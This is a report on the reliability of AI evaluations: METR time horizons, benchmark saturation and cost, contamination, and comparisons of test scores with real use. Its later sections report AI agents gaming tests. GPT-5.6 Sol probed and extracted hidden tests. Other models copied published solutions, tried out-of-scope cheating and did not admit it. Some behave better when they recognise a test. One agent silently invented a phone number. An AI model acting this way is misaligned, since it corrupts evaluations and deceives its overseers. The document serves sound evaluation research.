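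| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower with reasonable alternatives |
| Excluding public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for other models |
| Errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with a plausible range of 0–60% |
| Treating tasks over eight hours as eight-hour tasks | 10–15% lower |

The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on easy tasks strongly affect the fit. They flatten the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved.

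One remedy is to give all the models the same slope. METR tested this by hiding one group of related tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. A shared slope gave the best predictions of the methods METR tried. It also lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over eight.

Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope predicts better, but questioned the assumption in METR's curve that every doubling of task length is an equal increase in difficulty. They let the data determine the relationship instead, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute tasks. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. Equal distances on METR's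 chart can therefore represent very unequal gains in ability, though Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The human times are also uncertain. METR found that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. If errors are independent, taking the geometric mean of four successful attempts would usually give an estimate within a factor of about 1.7 of the true length.

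Random errors in task lengths tend to inflate a model's horizon. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, so a model that passes them gets too much credit. METR tried to estimate this bias by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons rose, and projecting the trend back to zero error. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method extrapolates beyond any real data, and METR warns readers not to rely on the exact number.

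Other corrections would raise the horizons. METR leaves out failed human attempts, but someone giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included these failures and got horizons 28% to 47% higher. METR has argued that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length, so the right correction may be smaller.

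ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task took people twice as long as estimated, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. In an earlier note on the method's limits, METR acknowledged that most of its long tasks had no human timings, so it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

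### Adding longer tasks

METR agrees that the natural response to saturation is to write longer tasks, but timing people on them quickly becomes expensive. If four people each spent 40 hours on a task at $150 an hour, timing it would cost $24,000, and a set of 30 would cost $720,000. Some of those people would probably fail the task. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and used estimates for the rest.

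METR published a new task suite on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the suite includes much longer tasks and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week. Time horizons have been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, so METR has raised the ceiling on the task lengths it can measure partly by relying more on its least certain data.

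Very long tasks may also differ in kind from shorter ones. Most human projects that take months involve other people, but METR's earlier suites contained only self-contained tasks. METR has pointed out that a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do one alone. Without tasks that include a manager, evaluators can't tell from the data which is true.

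In November, METR added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. None was good enough for METR to use, although one by Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". These tasks are few and their scores depend on who marks them, so a second laboratory would find the result harder to reproduce than that of a test a program can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) addresses the separate dispute over whether long-task scores predict real work, and argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what models can do.

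Longer tasks also wouldn't help evaluators measure very high reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Saturation in other benchmarks

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks and found that nearly half were already saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and those written by experts lasted longer than those written by crowdworkers. Keeping the test data private made no difference, because models can become able to work out answers they haven't memorized.

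FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, shows how quickly even expert questions can become too easy. The best models solved less than 2% of the problems when Epoch AI introduced the set in November 2024, and 94% by September 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

A benchmark becomes less informative well before models reach 100%. In the statistical models that NIST recommends, the information that one attempt at a question gives about a model's ability is p(1−p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so it takes about 530 questions at 95% to measure ability as precisely as 100 questions at 50%. As scores rise, faulty questions also make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

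A saturated benchmark can still be useful. A buyer can use an old test to check whether a cheap model can do school maths, for example. But evaluators who want to rank the best models or detect a new dangerous ability need new tests, and each new test breaks the series of comparable results.

### Token budgets

An agent may fail a task because it reached the evaluator's limit on tokens, time or money while it was still making progress, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model couldn't do the tasks.

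In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested how the token budget affects AI models' performance in cyberattacks, using seven models and two simulated networks, one of which required 32 steps to attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase let models complete roughly the same number of additional steps, with no sign of a plateau. Using the larger budget took no special technical skill.

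For example, if an agent averages 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 steps with 100 million, this pattern predicts about 13 steps with 32 million. None of these averages is the model's true score, so two laboratories that stop at 10 million and 100 million tokens could each repeat their own result exactly and still disagree about how dangerous the model is.

Newer models also did better with the same budget. With 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. A comparison of two models therefore needs the same budget for both, or results at several budgets. If a company gives its new model ten times as many tokens as the old one, the difference in scores will combine the effect of the better model with the effect of the larger budget.

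Even equal token limits may not be fair, because token prices differ between models and two models may need different numbers of tokens for the same work. Evaluators can instead set equal limits on money or time, but prices change and servers vary in speed. The right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. A security agency might care about what an attacker could do with $10,000, while a company might want to know what an agent can finish overnight.

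METR checks whether each model had a sufficient token budget. This is easy when extra tokens stop improving performance, but if performance keeps rising, as it did in the British tests, no budget is clearly sufficient. A published score is then incomplete unless the token budget is reported with it.

METR has also developed a measure that includes the budget, called the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the amount of money at which people and an AI agent would achieve equal improvements. The agent is better value only below that amount. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed, and it let AI agents spend up to $10,000 per run.

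The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. This measure saturates less easily than a pass mark because an agent can keep improving the result. But METR based the human cost on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model, and describes it as very uncertain. METR also used only one task, so the result may not apply to other kinds of research.

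### Why testing can get more expensive as AI gets cheaper

Larger budgets make evaluations more expensive. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, an average of $1.84 per run, but costs have varied 33-fold between agent configurations.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected the costs of running three models once through several benchmarks with the same scaffold, as of June 2026:

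| Model | Commit0 (54 tasks) | GAIA (165 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Multimodal (517 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $64 | $297 | $935 | $641 |
| GPT-5.5 | $300 | $122 | $760 | $1,453 |
| Claude 5 | $674 | $1,305 | $715 | $2,270 |

Gemini was the most expensive of the three models on SWE-bench Verified and the cheapest on Commit0. A model's listed prices therefore aren't enough to predict the cost of an evaluation, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how many steps it takes before it stops.

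These figures are for single runs. If ten laboratories each ran SWE-bench Verified twice, the study would cost about $14,300 for Claude 5 alone. The same study on SWE-bench Multimodal would cost $45,400. These sums are small for a leading AI company but large for many university groups, so cost limits who can check published results.

Yet Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall that was much faster than the average.

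Both trends can be true because Epoch AI tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score, while evaluators usually want to test the newest models on the hardest tasks. Suppose a benchmark costs $1,000 to run with today's best model. At the average rate of decline, another model could reach the same score for about $77 next year. But by then evaluators will want to test a new best model, and the old tasks may be too easy for it.

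If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they'll grow about tenfold in a year, and tasks that challenge the best model will be about ten times as long. If agents used ten times as many tokens on those tasks, and the best model's price per token stayed the same, each attempt would cost ten times as much. This is only an illustration, because agents may not need tokens in proportion to human working time. Still, falling prices make it cheaper to repeat old evaluations without necessarily making new ones affordable.

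### Running fewer questions

Evaluators can save money by running only part of a benchmark. Item response theory, the family of statistical models behind NIST's ability and difficulty estimates, helps them choose better questions than they would get at random. Evaluators use earlier models' results to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They then select a small set of questions that gives the most information and use a new model's answers to predict its score on the rest.

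Testing on a subset of questions works very well for static benchmarks, in which a model only answers questions. The 2024 method *tinyBenchmarks* used 100 selected questions to estimate scores on MMLU, which has about 14,000. Researchers have generally made static benchmarks 100 to 200 times smaller with little loss of accuracy, but they have made agent benchmarks only 2 to 3.5 times smaller.

Agent benchmarks can't be cut as much as MMLU, partly because they have fewer tasks to begin with. Cutting MMLU by a factor of 140 leaves 100 questions, but cutting the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by the same factor would leave about four. Agent tasks are expensive to write, so designers already keep the number small. If an evaluator needs 100 tasks for an acceptable margin of error, they can cut SWE-bench Verified by a factor of five at most.

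Agent results are also harder to predict. Many MMLU questions test similar knowledge, and hundreds of models have answered them, so there is plenty of data on which questions models tend to get right or wrong together. Fewer agents have attempted a typical agent benchmark, and a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, a 2026 study of eight benchmarks, found that predictions of agents' exact scores got worse when the scaffold changed, but predictions of their ranking stayed fairly accurate.

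That study kept only the tasks that earlier agents had passed between 30% and 70% of the time, which reduced the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Costs could fall by less if agents spend more on the remaining tasks than on the easy ones it dropped.

A selection of tasks can also become outdated. Tasks that half of last year's agents passed may be easy for this year's, and the most useful tasks may now be ones that all of last year's agents failed. If evaluators keep the old selection, agents' scores will reach the ceiling sooner than they would on the full benchmark.

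A small set also can't reveal much about rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 500, a random set of 100 questions will miss the problem 82% of the time, while a set of 14,000 would draw about 28 such answers. Choosing the questions that best measure general ability wouldn't reliably fix this, because dangerous answers may have little to do with ability. A reduced benchmark is therefore better suited to tracking progress during development than to deciding whether a model is safe to release.

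### Stopping runs early

Shi and colleagues save money within each task instead. In one of their examples, an agent fixed a software bug at step 23 but kept testing until step 45. Someone who knew the correct solution could have stopped the run halfway and recorded the same result. Other agents keep repeating a failed edit, which makes their failure easy to predict.

EarlyEval learns these patterns from more than 21,000 earlier runs. After each step, one program estimates the probability that the agent will succeed and another the probability that it will fail. Both use records of what the agent has done, such as how often it has edited files, run tests or repeated itself. They also use the text of its actions and, where possible, compare its work with a known solution. If either estimate passes a threshold the evaluator set in advance, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted result.

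The researchers trained the programs on all but one agent, tested them on the agent they had left out, and repeated this for every agent. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted 95% of their results correctly. It cut steps by 26% and changed each agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. The ranking of the 16 agents barely changed. On the other two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon, it cut steps by 13% to 25%.

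Those errors are small enough for many purposes. Stopping 35% of 500 runs with 95% accuracy would produce about nine wrong results, and false successes would partly cancel false failures. But an average change of 1.1 points is too large for comparing two agents that are one point apart.

EarlyEval may also be less accurate for agents unlike those it learned from. For example, if earlier agents almost always failed after making the same mistake three times, EarlyEval might stop a stronger new agent that could have recovered, and record a failure. Evaluators would then miss the progress they want to detect. They could check for this by letting a random sample of the stopped runs finish.

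Shi and colleagues suggest combining early stopping with smaller sets of tasks. If a benchmark became 3.5 times smaller and each remaining run cost 26% less, the total cost would fall by a factor of about 4.7, far less than the 100-fold savings on static tests. The evaluator would also have incomplete transcripts for the runs that were stopped early.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what an agent wrote and did, including its tool calls and their results. Evaluators need it to find out whether a task was broken, whether the agent ran out of tokens, and whether it cheated. A transcript of one million tokens is about 750,000 words and would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Token budgets often count the same text again at each step, so a run that uses 100 million tokens may have a much shorter transcript. With six attempts per task, METR's January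 suite produces 1,368 runs per model.

Nobody can read all of that, so METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs. Its staff also look for some by hand, and several reviewers check every flagged run before METR changes a score. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs should need only about a day. Princeton's team also used language models to inspect the logs from its leaderboard, and found agents that searched the internet for the benchmark instead of solving the task.

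These checks can completely change a result. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than it had for any other public model using the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model used its submissions to get information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

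| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures robust. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Excluding the runs avoids that assumption but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The third method treats exploiting a bug as if it were the skill METR wanted to test.

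A second laboratory could therefore run the same model on the same tasks and get a very different horizon if its reviewers were stricter or missed more cheating. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which gives laboratories another reason to publish them.

Errors by the automatic search for cheating matter most on long tasks, because METR's five tasks of 16 hours or more produce only 30 runs per model. If the search missed seven runs that succeeded by cheating, the measured success rate on those tasks would be 23 percentage points too high.

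To find out how much the search misses, people have to read some of the transcripts it didn't flag, and even that leaves a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers read 60 randomly chosen transcripts out of 1,300 and found no cheating, the 95% upper limit on the cheating rate would still be about 6%, or nearly 80 undetected cases.

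## Comparisons of test results with real use

A hard, reproducible test can still be a poor guide to how a model performs in real use. Real users leave out facts, work in other languages, use other tools and have more to lose from a wrong answer. *Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review that listed several checks of construct validity, also counted how often benchmark designers carry out such checks.

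For the review, 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what evidence its designers gave for its validity.

| What the designers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to test | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
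| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions concerned ideas that researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. The percentages are approximate because agreement between experts who read the same 46 papers was only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Practice may have improved since 2024.

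The review uses the AIME maths competition to show how the choice of questions limits what a score means. AIME bans calculators, so its writers pick numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model that does well on AIME might still make mistakes with larger numbers.

### Medical advice with and without people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared models' test scores with what happened when people used the same models. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, and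 collected 600 responses per group.

When the models received the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they named one about 69% of the time. The participants' own final answers included one less than 34.5% of the time. People in the control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Both groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

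Some of the loss occurred because participants didn't tell the models enough. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information. More was lost when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 39% of the conditions correct.

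Standard tests didn't predict these failures. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results in each scenario were unrelated to the real participants' results. They also varied too little, with either all ten or none choosing the right course of action in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario.

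The study shows that a model can get a nearly perfect score without helping its users, but it doesn't show how well people would do with today's models. The models it tested date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants also weren't actually ill, and people may describe their own symptoms better or worse when they are frightened.

Users with more training can get very different results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students may have been better at judging the model's suggestions, but the two trials used different cases, so the comparison can't prove this.

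The format of a medical test matters too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on cases written by clinicians. The system advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in about 52% of the emergencies. When friends or family played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated parts of the evaluation and concluded that the test's format affects how the model behaves, but it doesn't claim that natural conversation would fix the problem. The 52% failure rate therefore applies to one model in one format, and is weak evidence of how often real patients get bad advice.

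### Other languages and places

Whether an answer is right can depend on the user's country. In one conversation from Bean and colleagues' study, a model gave a UK participant part of an American phone number and recommended calling Australia's emergency number. A licensing exam wouldn't reveal this error, because it tests medical knowledge, not where to get help.

Translating a benchmark tests the effect of language but keeps the original country's assumptions. The American institute measured this kind of effect when it tested Llama 3.1 405B in 14 languages. An exam written locally changes both the language and the content. To find out which one causes a lower score, evaluators need the translated benchmark, the local exam, and an English translation of the local exam. If the model does well on the local exam in English but badly in the original language, the language is the likely problem.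 If it does badly in both, it probably lacks local knowledge.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Software gives a more direct comparison because project maintainers routinely decide whether to accept new code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models without knowing who had written them. METR counted a change as rejected if it had failed the benchmark's tests.

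The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections were a matter of taste or changing standards. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After the adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

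METR reports a standard error of 2.7 points for the gap, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 reviews and has a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. METR's published averages imply that the models scored about 58% on the benchmark and that maintainers accepted about 23% of their attempts before the adjustment. Dividing 23% by the two ends of the interval gives 42% and 28%, so the gap could be from about 16 to 30 points.

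A person whose code is rejected can usually revise it, but the models had only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may write code that maintainers like better.

### Two trials of AI coding tools

METR has also measured whether AI saves programmers time. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

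A second trial started in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the second trial unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

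Holding back tasks from a trial can distort its result. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and all tasks are equally long. The true average saving is about 17%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the other half make up only a fifth of the tasks in the trial, and the measured saving falls to 10%. Adding more developers or tasks wouldn't correct this.

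METR's released data fit this explanation. TFD (2026) reanalyzed them in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers mostly held back tasks of that kind, the true overall speedup was larger than 6%, but nobody can calculate how much larger without data on the missing tasks.

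METR also had trouble measuring time. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. Others produced work of different quality with and without AI. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and randomizing by developer instead of by task. The last option would stop developers from holding back tasks, but even fewer might agree to spend the whole trial without AI.

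### Contamination

A benchmark score may also fail to predict performance in real use because the model saw the questions during training. This contamination is most likely when the questions are public or come from existing sources. *Measuring what Matters* found that 38% of benchmarks reused earlier data or human exams.

Evaluators can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing a model's scores on the old and new questions. A lower score on the new questions could mean that the model memorized the old ones, or that the new ones are harder. Testing a model that finished training before the old questions were published can help show which explanation is right, because that model can't have memorized either set.

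Suppose a new model gets 90% on the public questions and 82% on the new ones, while the older model gets 60% and 57%. In log-odds, the scale that NIST's statistical models use, the older model's score falls by 0.12. The same fall would lower the new model's score to about 89%. Difficulty therefore explains about one point of its eight-point drop, and contamination, or practice on very similar questions, could explain the other seven. With 200 new questions, however, the 82% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so small amounts of contamination are hard to detect.

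Rewriting old questions, for example by changing the names and numbers, takes less work than writing new ones and keeps the difficulty closer to the original. But a model that has memorized the method for one question can still apply it to the rewritten version, so a stable score doesn't rule out contamination.

Developers have given up on some public benchmarks partly for this reason. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) describes OpenAI's February 2026 argument that contamination and badly designed tests stop SWE-bench Verified from measuring progress at the frontier. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Unlike contamination, badly designed tests can lower scores. OpenAI explains that a project's tests may reject a correct solution because their writers wanted to check one particular change. METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for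 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of them, but with so few problems, the true share of problems with valid failed changes could be as high as 18%.

Keeping the questions secret prevents memorization, but the study of 60 benchmarks found that it doesn't make a benchmark last longer. Developers can still train a model on tasks that closely resemble the secret test without seeing it. The model's score will then rise faster than its ability in other kinds of work.

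### Agents that exploit flaws in a test

An agent can also find an answer during the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST calls this solution contamination, and it can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model. NIST says agents are especially likely to find unintended solutions because they can run code and often have internet access.

In late 2025, CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for such cases and had people check each successful one. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a published solution and one in which o3 had. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice copied from a later version of the software, and o4-mini passed five tasks without a real solution. Five tasks add about one percentage point to a score on that benchmark. On CAISI's own 15-task version of CVE-Bench, which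 tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws, several models passed some tasks without using the intended flaw. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones on most of the benchmarks, and the search may have missed some cases.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how often models tried to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI counted any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating, and every model tried it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported rates including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, based on 475 runs each. The differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

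AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. The problem could still grow, because a more capable model may succeed more often and be harder to catch. When asked, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI checks transcripts by hand and believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

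Some tests are also easy to pass by accident. Zhu and colleagues audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found that an agent could pass τ-bench tasks with empty responses. In seven of the benchmarks, an agent could pass a task without the intended skill or couldn't pass it even with that skill. In seven, the scoring could misjudge the result. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design.

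| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Paid programming jobs | An agent could score 100% without doing any |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Use of websites | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Use of a computer | 28 points too low |

Some of these figures are more informative than others. The SWE-Lancer figure describes what an agent could do, but doesn't show that any published score was wrong. The KernelBench figure comes from rechecking code that an AI system actually produced. The OSWorld figure equals the share of browser tasks that had stopped working (13 of 46), so it may be based on the assumption that the agent would have passed all of them.

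Once evaluators know about a flaw, they can often fix it. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench during its development and removed an overestimate of about 33 points. CAISI planned to adopt later corrections to the same benchmark, although scores from before and after a correction aren't comparable.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it does elsewhere, which could make its safety score repeatable but wrong. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems are typically aware of being tested and behave better when they are. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of ordinary conversations but in only 1% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, evaluators will measure 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.8%. Another laboratory that uses the same tests will also get about 1.8%.

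The calculation requires knowing how often the model recognizes a test and how much this changes its behaviour. Researchers have mostly measured the first. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They had another model read each model's outputs for signs that it had recognized the test, and they looked for a signal of this in its internal computations.

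At least 94% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. However, a signal inside the network, measured at the best point, distinguished a randomly chosen real conversation from a randomly chosen test question more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The two measures hardly agreed on which prompts the models recognized, with correlations below 0.19. A low rate of stated awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model can't tell tests from real use.

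The internal signal isn't conclusive either. Real chats and benchmark questions differ in style and subject, so the signal may reflect those differences rather than whether the model treats the text as a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and also found that the results were barely correlated. It concluded that researchers should say which kind of awareness they measured. Larger commercial models may be different. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

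Researchers disagree more about how much evaluation awareness affects behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports a measurable effect on safety results. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found that suppressing the internal signal of awareness made models refuse fewer harmful requests, which seems to show that awareness had made them more careful. But some parts of the network involved in awareness are also involved in refusing. Correcting for this overlap restored some of the refusals while awareness stayed suppressed, so at least some of the drop was a side effect of the method. Awareness may account for some of the remaining drop.

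A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less for tests of ability, because knowing this isn't enough to solve a hard problem. Failures are harder to interpret than successes, since a model could deliberately do badly. METR has started to look for deliberate underperformance as well as cheating.

### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers test agents in the real world instead of making benchmarks more realistic. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluation" for a long, realistic task that an agent attempts once or a few times. People can help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and researchers judge the result mainly by reading the logs.

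In the first experiment, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had.

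The logs showed details that a pass mark would have left out. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form without telling anyone. The finished app had a sound button that did nothing. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied, until, without being asked, it found a cheaper way to check.

The researchers told the agent that it was in an evaluation. They argued that getting an app published shows that the agent can do it, whether or not it knows it is being evaluated. They also suspect that the agent was encouraged to invent the phone number by its instructions, which said the researchers would count avoidable requests for help.

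One success in one attempt shows that something is possible, but not that it is likely, because the result is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 2.5%. Twenty attempts would give a much better estimate but could cost $20,000 and would send 20 trivial apps to Apple's reviewers. Apple could also change its process between attempts, and later agents could read about the experiment online. Kapoor and colleagues accept that others can't repeat such a test exactly or use it to rank models. They published the logs, so a second team can at least check their account.

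### Data from everyday use

Researchers can study records of everyday use without setting up a test. Epoch AI analyzed the code that people contributed to OpenAI's public Codex project and had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced developer without AI. By these estimates, one contributor's work from a single day would have taken more than 24 hours in a small but growing share of cases. Nobody timed a developer on these changes, so a bias shared by the three models could inflate every estimate.

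Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to calculate that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and outsiders can't check the most important one without access to Anthropic's code.

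Medical products collect similar records. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* studied 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free website that advises people about their symptoms. Users could choose between a questionnaire and a chat with a language model. The logs contain the advice and what users said they would do next, but not whether the advice was right or whether users followed it. Because users chose which version to use, any difference between the two groups could come from the users rather than the tool.

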